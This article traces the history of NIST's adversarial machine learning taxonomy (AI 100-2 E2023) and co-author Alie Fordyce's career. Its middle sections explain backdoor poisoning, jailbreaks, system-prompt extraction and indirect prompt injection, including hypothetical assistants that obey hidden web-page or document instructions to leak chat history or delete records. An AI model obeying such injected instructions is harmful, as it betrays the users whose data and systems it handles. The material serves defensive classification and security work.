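# Alie Fordyce and the origins and release of NIST AI 100-2 E2023, the US taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

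## Attacks on machine learning and NIST's drafts of 2019 and 2023

NIST AI 100-2 E2023, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a voluntary report that names and classifies attacks on machine-learning systems and the defences against them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version in January 2024. Its four authors are Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the company Robust Intelligence. They wrote it to give AI developers and security specialists a common language that later standards and practice guides could build on (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024).

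NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, works on measurement science, standards and technology. Its Information Technology Laboratory develops tests, reference data and technical analyses for others to use. NIST does not regulate the companies that build AI systems, and Vassilev and colleagues state that their report does not have the force of law. Rules written by other bodies can still make NIST's work more influential. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from ordinary software security. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, and when federal rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, readers usually take "known" to mean listed in that database.

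### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. In many of these attacks, the attacker sends inputs that the model would normally accept, or adds material to its training data, without breaking into the system.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Researchers have done this to a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. In the digital version, the attacker starts with an image *x* and looks for the smallest change *δ* that makes the classifier *f* choose a particular wrong class *t*:

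minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

An attacker who can inspect the model uses the gradient of its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, to compute which pixels to change. An attacker without that access can send the model many slightly different images and work out the changes from its outputs. Oprea and Vassilev (2023) wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the draft that preceded the final report, that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

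A poisoning attack takes place earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Spam filters were an early target. The attacker sends spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. Once the filter has trained on these messages, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and sorts mail wrongly.

Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. One such attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, and an attacker has one person's record and can query the model. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples from their training data. If the error on this record falls below a threshold, such as the average error on the training examples, the attacker concludes that the model was trained on it and that the person therefore has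 the disease.

By 2020 academics had written a great deal about such attacks, but they often used words differently from the people who defend computer systems. Spring and colleagues give the example of "threat model". In academic AML the term means an assumption, often a mathematical limit on how far the attacker may change an input, while operational security staff use it for a finding about what real attackers can do or have done. The assumption and the finding can differ greatly. For example, an intruder with write access to a file can usually change all of it, so a defence against small changes may be irrelevant.

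The term "AML" had no settled meaning. Some researchers used it for generative adversarial networks, a way of training models that has nothing to do with security. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from NIST's own National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), used it for the attacks themselves, defining AML as the process of extracting information about a system or learning to manipulate its inputs. Security catalogues also had little on AML. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software and hardware weaknesses begun by the MITRE Corporation, had one entry on it. Spring and colleagues compared the CWE with a list of 11 deliberate failure modes from a Microsoft and Harvard project and concluded that at least ten entries were missing.

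### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its general guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (Tabassi, 2023), on 26 January 2023. The framework sets out a method for managing the risks of AI systems, for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern concerns an organisation's policies and responsibilities and applies to all stages of its risk management. The other three (roughly, identifying risks, assessing them and acting on them) can apply to a single system or to one stage of its life. The attack taxonomy came out as a companion to the framework, and NIST presents the final report as an aid to putting the AI RMF into practice.

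Oprea and Vassilev took the terms security, resilience and robustness for their draft from the AI RMF. Security here means protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) had already used the definitions of the other two terms from NIST's cybersecurity glossary, in which robustness is reliable operation across a range of conditions, including attacks, and resilience is the ability to adapt and to recover from disruption. Oprea and Vassilev gauge all three by risk, which depends on how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use, and they do not cover how to estimate likelihoods.

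### Draft NIST IR 8269 (October 2019)

NIST released the precursor of AI 100-2 on 30 October 2019 as Draft NIST IR 8269. Elham Tabassi, later the author of the AI RMF, was its only author from NIST. The other four, Kevin J. Burns, Michael Hadjimichael, Andres D. Molina-Markham and Julian T. Sexton, worked for MITRE. Tabassi and her colleagues wanted to help secure AI applications against manipulation, and wrote mainly for machine-learning researchers and practitioners. They reviewed more than a dozen surveys of the field, relied most on five, and merged the terms into one hierarchy with a glossary.

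The hierarchy's three branches are attacks, defences and consequences. Tabassi and colleagues matched these to parts of a standard risk assessment, with attacks corresponding to threats, defences (or the lack of them) to vulnerabilities, and consequences to impacts. Under attacks they recorded the target, the technique and the attacker's knowledge. They listed data access and poisoning as techniques at training time, and evasion and "oracle" attacks as techniques against a model already in use. In an oracle attack, the attacker queries the model to learn about it or its data. Most of what the later editions call privacy attacks are oracle attacks. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two, reasoning that an attack's result also depends on the defences and may differ from what the attacker wanted.

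NIST asked for comments on the draft by 16 December 2019. Spring and colleagues give the closing date as 30 January 2020, which suggests that NIST extended the period. Three of them had commented on behalf of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the SEI published their comments.

SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* criticised the draft for describing attacks on algorithms and saying too little about systems in use. Its example is a model that counts the people in a video frame and sometimes misses anyone in a winter hat. If the model monitors a locked door, an intruder could breach security by putting on a hat and slipping in behind an employee. In a pharmacy that uses the same model to plan staffing, the hat spoils the count but doesn't breach security, because the pharmacy's security policy is about protecting customers' identities.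 Whether a flaw is a vulnerability therefore depends on the security policy, a term missing from the draft. SEI also found that some definitions fitted only classifiers. For example, Tabassi and colleagues had defined poisoning by the number of misclassified samples, which leaves out tampering with a model that groups unlabelled data. Several other terms conflicted with NIST's existing cybersecurity definitions.

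In their 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues called the draft essentially an attempt to synthesise the academic surveys, and expected the next draft to be better. The NCCoE was still reviewing comments in December 2020, and NIST never issued a second draft under the number 8269.

### The initial public draft of March 2023

On 8 March 2023 NIST withdrew the 2019 draft and replaced it with the initial public draft of AI 100-2 E2023. Its only authors were Oprea and Vassilev, who stated that they had contributed equally. None of the five earlier authors appeared on the title page, nor did Fordyce and Anderson. Oprea and Vassilev drew on the research literature, conversations with experts and their own research. They did not try to cover everything, because a search for AML papers from 2021 and 2022 alone had returned more than 5,000 results.

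They classify an attack along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Main values in the March 2023 draft |
|---|---|
| Learning method and stage | Method, such as supervised, unsupervised, reinforcement or federated learning; stage, either training or deployment |
| Attacker's goals and objectives | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control of training data, model, test data or source code; limits on control of labels; query access |
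| Attacker's knowledge | White-box (full), gray-box (partial), black-box (minimal) |

A backdoor attack shows how the scheme works. In BadNets, a 2017 attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them as a class of the attacker's choice. The classifier learns to link the patch with that class. Later, when the attacker puts the patch on any image, the classifier assigns it to the chosen class, but it classifies other images as usual. The attack begins at the training stage, and its objective is an integrity violation. It requires control of both training data and test data, a combination that Oprea and Vassilev found in no other kind of attack.

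This arrangement undid part of the 2019 scheme. Consequences and defences no longer had their own branches. Availability, integrity and privacy became objectives of the attacker, much as in the surveys from which Tabassi and colleagues had departed. Oprea and Vassilev discuss defences under the attacks they are meant to counter. They also describe them more modestly, as mitigations that "manage" the consequences of attacks, whereas Tabassi and colleagues wrote of defences meant to "prevent or mitigate" those consequences.

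Some of the changes match what the SEI commenters had asked for. Attacker goals, which they had listed as a missing term, became a dimension of the taxonomy, though the commenters had meant motives such as profit or espionage. Poisoning came to mean any attack during the training stage, whether or not it causes misclassification. The commenters got less of what they wanted on deployed systems, where Oprea and Vassilev covered only attacks through a model's public interface and left out attacks on the underlying platform.

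Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks each have a chapter in the draft. The chapter on evasion is discouraging about defences. In three studies that Oprea and Vassilev cite, researchers got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, seven defences that hide a model's gradients, and 13 further defences. Gradient masking and defensive distillation, both on the 2019 list of defences, were among the approaches that such attacks overcame. Oprea and Vassilev consider three approaches resilient so far:

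- adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data;
- randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer under random noise;
- formal verification, which proves mathematically that small changes cannot alter the output.

The first two usually cost accuracy, and formal verification is hard to apply to large models.

Poisoning attacks on availability damage the whole model, so defenders can see the damage in its ordinary performance figures. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answers for only a few chosen inputs, and Oprea and Vassilev call it notoriously hard to defend against. They recommend cleaning the training data and using cryptographic checks on where data and models come from.

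The main mitigation against privacy attacks is differential privacy, which adds randomness to a computation so that no single record can affect the output much. In the original definition, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^*ε*, where *ε* is a parameter, so a small *ε* gives strong protection. The US Census Bureau used *ε* = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows the probability to change by a factor of more than 300 million in the worst case. Oprea and Vassilev cite this as an example of the large values common in practice, and add that the privacy people actually get is difficult to estimate. Differential privacy does not guarantee protection against attackers who try to copy the model or learn overall properties of the training data.

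They see a general weakness behind these. The widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can rely on, so designing mitigations is, in their words, "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process".

The draft covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only briefly. In the introduction, Oprea and Vassilev warn that these models can leak addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, and that items repeated more often in the training data leak more readily. In a short passage on memorisation, they describe how researchers planted artificial secrets in a language model's training data and then extracted them, and how later work recovered real training data from GPT-2. Near the end, they list very large models as a difficulty for robust training. The final report added a separate taxonomy for generative AI and a section on prompt injection,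 in which an input makes a language model depart from its intended instructions.

Oprea and Vassilev thank an unusually specific list of commenters:

- US agencies: the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence;
- Germany's Federal Office for Information Security;
- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Georgia Tech;
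- Google and the SEI, which they count as industry.

They write that these bodies commented on "the draft version of this paper" without identifying the draft. It is most likely the 2019 draft, which the SEI is known to have commented on, but it could also be an unpublished version. It cannot be the March 2023 text, because the comment period for that text opened on the day it appeared.

In its announcement, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), the institute put four questions to the public:

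- What are the latest attacks on existing AI models?
- Which recent mitigations are likely to last?
- Which trends in AI could transform industry or society, and what vulnerabilities and possible mitigations come with them?
- Does any new terminology need standardising?

The comment period for the 2023 draft ran almost seven months, to 30 September 2023, compared with less than seven weeks in the original schedule for the 2019 draft. NIST wanted the time to attract contributors and keep the taxonomy up to date. On 2 October, Mitchell (2023) reported in *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’* that the period had closed. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI four weeks later.

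NIST has not posted the comments it received in those months, though they can be requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The draft's supplemental material includes none of them (NIST 2023), and in the final report Vassilev and colleagues thank the commenters without naming them. NIST's document history lists only the draft of October 2019, the draft of 8 March 2023 and the final report of 4 January 2024, so there was a single public draft in 2023. The generative AI taxonomy went into the final report without a public draft of its own.

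## The final report of January 2024 and what it added

NIST's editorial review board approved the final report on 2 January 2024, and NIST published it on 4 January. The report is labelled E2023 most likely because Oprea and Vassilev had already put that label on their draft. NIST's rules for its technical publications let authors choose between numbering revisions sequentially and identifying editions by year. E2023 identifies the edition, and the recommended citation gives 2024 as the year of publication.

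### Changes from the March 2023 draft

| Feature | Draft, March 2023 | Final report, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | One for all AI systems | One for predictive AI and one for generative AI |
| Dimensions | Four | Five, with the type of system added |
| Attacker's objectives | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise | The same three, plus abuse violation for generative AI |
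| Attacker's capabilities | Six | The same six for predictive AI, four for generative AI |
| Supply chains | Scattered remarks | A section on attacks and mitigations, and another on open problems |
| Prompt injection | A few sentences near the end | Separate sections on direct and indirect injection |

The half of the final report on predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, is mostly the draft's text updated with newer research. The half on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is largely new. The list of references grew from 264 entries to 354.

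In the draft, Oprea and Vassilev noted that an attacker might steer a chatbot into giving harmful advice, and that such harms went beyond the ones in their taxonomy. The final report covers these harms under the fourth objective, abuse violations, in which an attacker repurposes a generative system for their own ends, such as producing hate speech, media that incites violence, or malicious code.

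Some smaller edits made the text more pessimistic. Vassilev and colleagues dropped the phrase "withstood the test of time" from the draft's description of the mitigations it would discuss. They also changed the description of advances in mitigation from "empirical in nature" to "empirical and limited in nature", and removed the ranking of membership inference as less harmful than attacks that reconstruct training data.

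The advice on chatbots, however, became less strict. The draft advised against deploying them anywhere users need to place a high degree of trust in their answers. The final report accepts such uses with "abundance of caution and continuous monitoring". Vassilev and colleagues give no reason for the change, although the final report describes many more attacks on chatbots than the draft did.

### The five dimensions

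The type of system, predictive or generative, determines which of the two taxonomies applies. The other four dimensions are the same as in the draft, with some additions for generative AI.

For predictive AI, the taxonomy's learning stages are still training and deployment. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues divide training into pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, a developer builds a general-purpose "foundation model" from very large amounts of mostly unlabelled data. In fine-tuning, the same developer or, often, another company adapts the model to a particular task. Developers collect much of the pre-training data from public websites, which exposes it to poisoning. In one study cited in the report, poisoning 0.001% of such a dataset was enough to cause targeted failures.

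The final report classifies attacks by the attacker's objective. An availability attack degrades the system's overall performance, for example with inputs that increase computing time and energy use. An integrity attack makes the system give wrong outputs. The privacy objective is unchanged from the draft, and the abuse objective applies only to generative AI.

**Capabilities.** The six for predictive AI are:

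- training data control, the ability to add or change training examples;
- model control, the ability to change the model's parameters;
- testing data control, the ability to change inputs to the model in use;
- label limit, which means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples;
- source code control, which extends to third-party software libraries;
- query access, the ability to send the model inputs and see its outputs.

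Label limit is an odd item on this list because it describes something the attacker cannot do. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list training data control, query access, source code control and resource control. Only resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while in use, is new, although they introduce all four as novel. The generative list omits model control, even though they write that model poisoning also affects generative systems, so an analyst classifying such an attack has to borrow the term from the predictive AI list.

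A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and any defences. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case to test systems against the worst possible opponent. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's training and can at most query it. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. The half of the report on generative AI has no section on attacker knowledge, so these definitions have to cover both halves.

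### Supply chains and prompt injection

Many generative AI projects start from a model or dataset that someone else has published. Several common model file formats allow a file to run arbitrary code when a user loads it, which security specialists usually treat as a critical vulnerability. Vassilev and colleagues recommend scanning model files regularly and using safer formats. Dataset publishers often distribute only a list of web addresses, and the content at those addresses can change later. If the publisher also supplies a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of each item, users can check that they have downloaded the original. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this may not scale to some of the largest datasets.

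The SEI commenters wanted more on whole systems in 2019, and the supply-chain section partly provides it. Vassilev and colleagues still leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, but not strictly, since they cover unsafe file loading, which is an ordinary software flaw.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the system has looked up all reach the model as text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs data as a command.

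In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. The attacker may want to abuse the model, typically by getting past the developer's safeguards (a jailbreak), or to extract private material, such as the developer's hidden instructions. Some techniques use the model's gradients and so need white-box access, while others rely on hand-written text. In a third group, one model generates attempts and another judges the results. This needs only query access, and a successful jailbreak may take a few dozen queries. Keeping a model's parameters secret offers only limited protection, because attacks developed on open models can also work on closed ones.

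The report cites a study in which a small fixed set of attack queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for every combination of model and dataset tested. It also cites researchers who found that models can reveal details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although they may attribute these details to the wrong person.

Indirect prompt injection works through outside content. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who controls one of those documents can place instructions in it without contacting the assistant. Such attacks can serve all four objectives. Nearly all the evidence in this part comes from a single paper by Greshake and colleagues, whose experiments included getting Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.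 The paper shows that the attacks were possible against commercial chatbots, but Vassilev and colleagues do not report how often the attacks succeeded.

### Two attacks classified

Two hypothetical cases show how the dimensions work together. In the first, a company trains a road-sign classifier on images from several contractors. One contractor alters some images and their labels so that the model will classify any sign with a certain small mark as a speed-limit sign. Once the system is in use, the contractor puts the mark on a stop sign.

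In the second, a user asks a language-model assistant to summarise a web page. The page contains hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to an outsider, and the assistant follows them.

| Dimension | Road-sign classifier | Assistant reading a web page |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive | Generative |
| Learning method and stage | Supervised learning; the attack begins in training and takes effect in deployment | Mostly unsupervised pre-training, which the attack does not touch; deployment |
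| Objective | Integrity violation | Privacy compromise |
| Capabilities | Training data control and testing data control | Resource control |
| Knowledge | Gray-box: part of the training data, but not the model's parameters | Black-box: no knowledge of how the model was trained |
| Name of the attack | Backdoor poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |

The first attack violates integrity rather than availability, because the classifier still reads unmarked signs correctly. If the contractor could supply images but not choose their labels, label limit would apply, making the attack a "clean-label" backdoor. An outside firm that trained the whole model could instead insert the backdoor through source code control.

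To a driver, this backdoor attack would look much like the evasion attack in which researchers put stickers on road signs, but the taxonomy classifies them separately. The sticker attack requires only testing data control and exploits a model that nobody has tampered with. Cleaning the training data might therefore remove the backdoor but would not help against the stickers.

The draft's four dimensions were enough to describe the road-sign case, but they fit the assistant badly. The closest capability in the draft is testing data control, but here an unsuspecting user, not the attacker, submits the input, and the assistant fetches the attacker's text. Resource control describes this directly.

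The objective in the second case depends on what the hidden text tells the assistant to do. Instructions to stop using its search function would be an attack on availability, and instructions to recommend a fraudulent website would be abuse. A deliberately wrong summary is harder to classify, because Vassilev and colleagues list it under both integrity and abuse. Two analysts could therefore follow the report correctly and classify the same attack differently, even though the report is meant to provide a common language.

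NIST's press release, *NIST Identifies Types of Cyberattacks That Manipulate Behavior of AI Systems*, adds to the confusion by defining abuse attacks as putting incorrect information into a source, such as a web page, that an AI system then absorbs. This definition leaves out jailbreaks by a system's own users, which the report counts as abuse. It also makes abuse sound like a technique, whereas the taxonomy classifies it as an objective.

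### The limits of defences

NIST also warned in the press release that AI developers have no foolproof defence. Vassilev said that securing AI algorithms involves unsolved theoretical problems, and added, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil."

Oprea said in the release that most of the attacks are fairly easy and require little knowledge of the system. Poisoning, for example, can require control of only "a few dozen training samples". In a training set of a few million examples, that would be roughly the 0.001% given in the report. Her figure does not hold for every kind of poisoning, since an attacker who damages a whole model only by changing labels needs to change a large percentage of them. In the report, Vassilev and colleagues are also more cautious about how easy the attacks are, and write that some are not practical enough to threaten real deployments.

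In its press release, NIST partly blames the size of training datasets, which are too large for people to monitor and filter. The report repeats the draft's more basic explanation that, without security proofs, researchers have to rely mostly on experiments to support their defences.

Some defences have mathematical limits that more engineering cannot remove. Tramèr showed that detecting altered inputs is essentially as hard as classifying them correctly. In principle, one can use a detector that works for all changes up to size *r* to build a classifier that withstands changes up to *r*/2, though the computation may be impractical. Good detectors are therefore unlikely to be an easy substitute for robust classifiers. Fang and colleagues proved a related impossibility result for detecting inputs unlike the training data when those inputs overlap with ordinary ones.

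Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. In the road-sign case, a mark that always appears with speed-limit signs might be the work of an attacker or part of how those signs look. The researchers' method can find and remove the tampered examples if the defender assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but its protection depends on that assumption being correct.

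Vassilev and colleagues describe defending against direct prompt injection with further safety training, input formats that separate instructions from user text, and filters on inputs and outputs. For indirect injection, they add removing instructions from retrieved documents, looking for anomalies in how the model forms its predictions, and using a second model as a moderator. None of these defenses gives full immunity. A moderator may miss disinformation, for instance, and later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Other researchers have found theoretical limits on how rigorously anyone can censor a language model, so Vassilev and colleagues also recommend conventional security measures such as controlled gateways to the model.

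Robustness also conflicts with other aims, including explainability. Systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust and less fair, while those optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that no system can be best on all these measures and that organisations will usually have to set priorities. Developers often store a model's numbers at lower precision so that it can run on a phone, but this amplifies errors and can make the model easier to attack.

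### What the report leaves to its users

The report covers the most widely studied and effective attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues state that neither the taxonomy nor the definitions are exhaustive. It excludes accidental faults and biased data, even though an attacker might exploit them.

The team could not decide from the report alone which threats to deal with first because, like the draft, it leaves out acceptable risk and likelihoods. The taxonomy covers both the dishonest contractor and the hostile web page, but a company exposed to both would have to work out for itself which is the greater danger.

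Choosing a defence is also difficult because papers on evasion and poisoning often test defences under different assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues write that the results are routinely impossible to compare, and they call for standard benchmarks. They also mention commercial tools for detecting prompt injection, but under NIST's usual disclaimer, naming a product is not a recommendation.

Vassilev and colleagues also leave open whether powerful open models should be allowed at all. They offer two opposing precedents without saying which one AI should follow. Society accepts that criminals can use strong cryptography, which is freely available, but it restricts access to genetic engineering because it considers the risks too great. They say the question should be resolved before models become so powerful that it is moot.

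## Alie Fordyce's part in the work

The final report has four authors. Apostol Vassilev is a computer scientist in NIST's Computer Security Division, and Alina Oprea is a professor at Northeastern University. Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce worked at Robust Intelligence, a company that sold software for testing and protecting AI models. Anderson was its chief technology officer. Fordyce led its product policy and had come to AI security from policy research.

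### Fordyce's career

Fordyce has a bachelor's degree in anthropology from Princeton. In 2021, while studying for a master's in human-computer interaction at Georgetown, she interned at the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington. According to her Wilson Center biography, she studied facial recognition as a way to explore wider questions of AI ethics.

In July of that year, Bowser, Carmona and Fordyce (2021), in *Unpacking Transparency to Support Ethical AI*, described five ways of making AI systems transparent:

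- telling people that they are subject to an automated system and obtaining their consent;
- assessing risks and sharing the assessment;
- opening data, algorithms or the development process to scrutiny;
- explaining how a system reached a decision;
- testing systems and publishing the results.

They recommended combining several of these, because each has gaps. Revealing how a system works can expose security flaws, for example, and people may never see an official notice about a system that affects them. They praised the New York police for publishing rules on surveillance technology, but found that the rules were vague about discipline and gave citizens no means of redress. They thought voluntary measures alone were probably not enough.

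The paper discusses NIST mainly as a tester of facial recognition. When NIST tested algorithms on masked faces during the pandemic, the best had error rates of about 3% and weaker ones 30–40%, compared with an average of 0.3% without masks. Bowser and colleagues wanted specialists in each field to add their own tests to NIST's general ones. They also noted that Congress had called on NIST to work on an AI risk management framework, which later became the AI RMF. Fordyce had written about NIST's role in AI well before she became an author of one of its reports. The paper treats security mostly as something openness could weaken, and it is not about AML.

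Her next known employer was Robust Intelligence, where she "led product policy", according to *Alie Fordyce's Blog Posts*, an author page on the website of Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary. The final report confirms that she worked at Robust Intelligence by January 2024. Her start date is less certain, because the August 2021 date comes from *Alie Fordyce*, an entry in The Org's career directory, which is not a first-hand source. The directory also dates Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence to October 2024, but a Cisco blog post of 10 September already describes the company as part of Cisco.

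At Cisco, Fordyce became an AI researcher in Foundation AI, a team that works on AI for cybersecurity and on the security of AI models. Cisco's page about her lists her specialities as AI safety, security, and policy product development and management. A 2026 article gives her title as product manager.

### What the record shows about the authorship

Fordyce and Anderson became authors between the draft of March 2023 and the final report. Oprea and Vassilev do not name either of them, or Robust Intelligence, in the draft's acknowledgements. In the final report, the four authors state that they contributed equally. There is no known public account of who wrote which part or how Fordyce and Anderson joined.

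The order of the names in the final report does not show who did more. It is reverse alphabetical (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Anderson), which puts Fordyce ahead of Anderson. The report does not explain the order, but Oprea and Vassilev noted in the draft that they had listed themselves alphabetically.

Fordyce and Anderson may have written much of the half on generative AI, which first appeared in the same version of the report as their names. If the four authors did equal shares of the whole report, the two of them probably did a good deal of the new material, because much of the half on predictive AI came from the draft. But authors often use statements of equal contribution, like the one in this report, simply to share credit. Oprea and Vassilev also had good reason to expand the subject themselves, since they had begun writing about language models in the draft and chatbots became much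 more prominent during 2023.

The section on supply chains is closest to the company's known interests. When Cisco introduced Foundation AI, it said experience at Robust Intelligence had shown that supply-chain flaws were among the biggest problems facing heads of security. One of its examples was model files that contain executable code, which the final report also covers. This is only a shared interest, and others in the field had it too.

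Robust Intelligence (2024) announced its part in the report on 9 January 2024, five days after publication. The company called the generative AI taxonomy the most notable change, but did not specifically claim to have written it. The announcement quotes Anderson and does not mention Fordyce. NIST's citation for the next edition, E2025, still lists both Anderson and Fordyce as authors.

### Fordyce's published views

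Fordyce's signed articles for Cisco and Splunk all appeared after the final report, and each has a co-author. They are evidence of positions she has publicly supported, but not of what she contributed to E2023.

**Cataloguing AI weaknesses.** Fordyce and Kate Farris, an applied scientist, argue in *Leveraging Hardened Cybersecurity Frameworks for AI Security*, posted on Cisco's blog on 10 September 2024, that companies should deal with AI flaws through systems their security teams already use. They recommend the CWE, which has more than 900 entries. Many organisations already use it when developing software, and many security tools incorporate it. Engineers who recognise a weakness during design can avoid the cost of dealing with it after release.

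A CWE entry describes a weakness in a system that could contribute to a vulnerability, while the NIST taxonomy classifies attacks. Suppose a company's chatbot turns questions from staff into commands that a database runs without any check. An attacker hides instructions in a document that the chatbot reads, and the chatbot writes a command that deletes the sales records. NIST calls this attack indirect prompt injection. The corresponding weakness is CWE-1426, the failure to validate the output of generative AI. Developers could correct this weakness by making the application reject commands that delete data, even if they cannot prevent the injection.

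In the catalogue's July 2024 release, the maintainers added CWE-1426 and updated CWE-1039 as an AI-related weakness. CWE-1039 covers automated recognition systems that do not adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to their inputs, which leaves them open to evasion attacks. The maintainers also added AI examples to older entries, such as those on command injection and SQL injection. In 2020, Spring and colleagues had found that at least ten entries were missing, so a single new entry supplied little of what was needed.

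Fordyce and Farris make a stronger case for flaws like CWE-1426 than for CWE-1039. Checking a chatbot's commands is ordinary engineering, but engineers who find that a model is susceptible to evasion still have no reliable fix. Fordyce and Farris do acknowledge that AI systems mix instructions and data, which makes their weaknesses harder to identify and manage than those in ordinary software.

A working group from industry, government and non-profit organisations reviews proposed AI entries for the CWE. Robust Intelligence was on its leadership committee, but Fordyce and Farris did not name the company's representative in their post. They introduced the post as the first in a series, although Cisco's page for Fordyce lists no sequel.

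Anderson and Fordyce wrote about E2025 in *Cisco Co-Authors Update to the NIST Adversarial Machine Learning Taxonomy*, published on Cisco's blog on 24 March 2025. They argue that a taxonomy helps people organise what they know about attacks and discuss new ones, and that this leads to more resilient systems and better-informed standards and policies. They also welcome the new edition's index of attacks, which makes it easier for other documents to refer to a particular entry.

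Much of this post repeats the company's January 2024 announcement. Its best-known line, about a "long tail effect in improving communication and collaboration", is a quotation from Anderson that the company had already used, so the post is weak evidence of Fordyce's own thinking. It gives no example of a shared term helping anyone stop an attack. Anderson and Fordyce also misname one category in the earlier edition, E2023, writing "misuse violations" instead of "abuse violations".

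On 5 August 2025 Anderson and Fordyce announced Cisco's partnership with Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, in a post on Cisco's blog, *Cisco's Foundation AI Advances AI Supply Chain Security With Hugging Face*. The library then held nearly 1.9 million models and was adding one every seven seconds on average. They argue that organisations will struggle to secure such a complex supply chain alone. Cisco agreed to scan every public file on the site with ClamAV, its free antivirus program, which could now detect malicious code in common model formats.

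This puts into practice the final report's advice to scan model files regularly, but it deals with only part of the problem. If a model has learned a backdoor from poisoned images, the backdoor is in its parameters, and a scan for malicious code would not find it.

Fordyce and Lauren Stemler, a security researcher at Cisco and Splunk, have since written *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*, about provenance, meaning where a model came from and how developers changed it. They explain how a model's history can get lost without anyone hiding it. One team fine-tunes a model, a second uses it to train a smaller one, and a third combines the result with other components and releases it under a new name. A company that requires extra checks on models from certain countries may then not know which models need them. Stemler and Fordyce advise companies to list the models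 they use, work out which rules apply, and consider tools for tracing a model's ancestry.

In *How Provenance Enables Responsible Open-Source AI Governance*, Stemler and Fordyce recommend recording this information when a company adopts, fine-tunes or deploys a model, instead of trying to reconstruct the full history later. In *Navigating the Hidden Legal Risks of AI Model Licensing*, they point out that some licences allow the provider to disable a model remotely, and others restrict its use once a company passes a certain size.

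These articles return to the subject of the 2021 paper by Bowser and colleagues, which was mainly concerned with public trust and the people AI systems affect. Fordyce and Stemler write for different readers, companies that want to manage their own legal and security risks.

Research Cisco published in 2026 supports the case for tracing models' ancestry, but also shows the limits of sorting models by country. The researchers compared Nemotron models from the American company NVIDIA with Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen models made up 12.0% of one catalogue, but 20.9% of the closest matches to the Nemotron models NVIDIA had built on Qwen. A company that checked only the publisher's country would miss this connection. Stemler and Fordyce include upstream sources in their definition of origin, although one of their examples is a tool that flags models by geography.

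### A security company among the authors

Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in the subject of the report. Its *AI Governance Policy Roundup (February 2024)* (2024) follows a summary of new AI policies with an advertisement for a platform that the company says protects models in real time and helps customers comply with regulations. The roundup also announces that the company has joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which it would work with NIST.

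The roundup has no named author. Fordyce's policy job makes her a plausible one, but it is unconfirmed whether she wrote it. The same is true of Robust Intelligence's *The White House Executive Order on AI* (2023), in which the company welcomed Executive Order 14110 as "a positive step forward". Because she may not have written either piece, neither is a reliable guide to her views.

The company's announcement of the NIST report shows how its interests could affect the message. The company begins by saying that attacks on AI systems are becoming more frequent and sophisticated. Its only figure comes from a survey in which 48% of heads of security named AI security as their most acute problem, which measures concern rather than attacks. The company then recommends real-time detection of prompt injection, without the final report's warning that no available defence gives full immunity. Anderson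 and Fordyce repeated the claim about attacks in 2025, this time with a survey about how well prepared organisations were.

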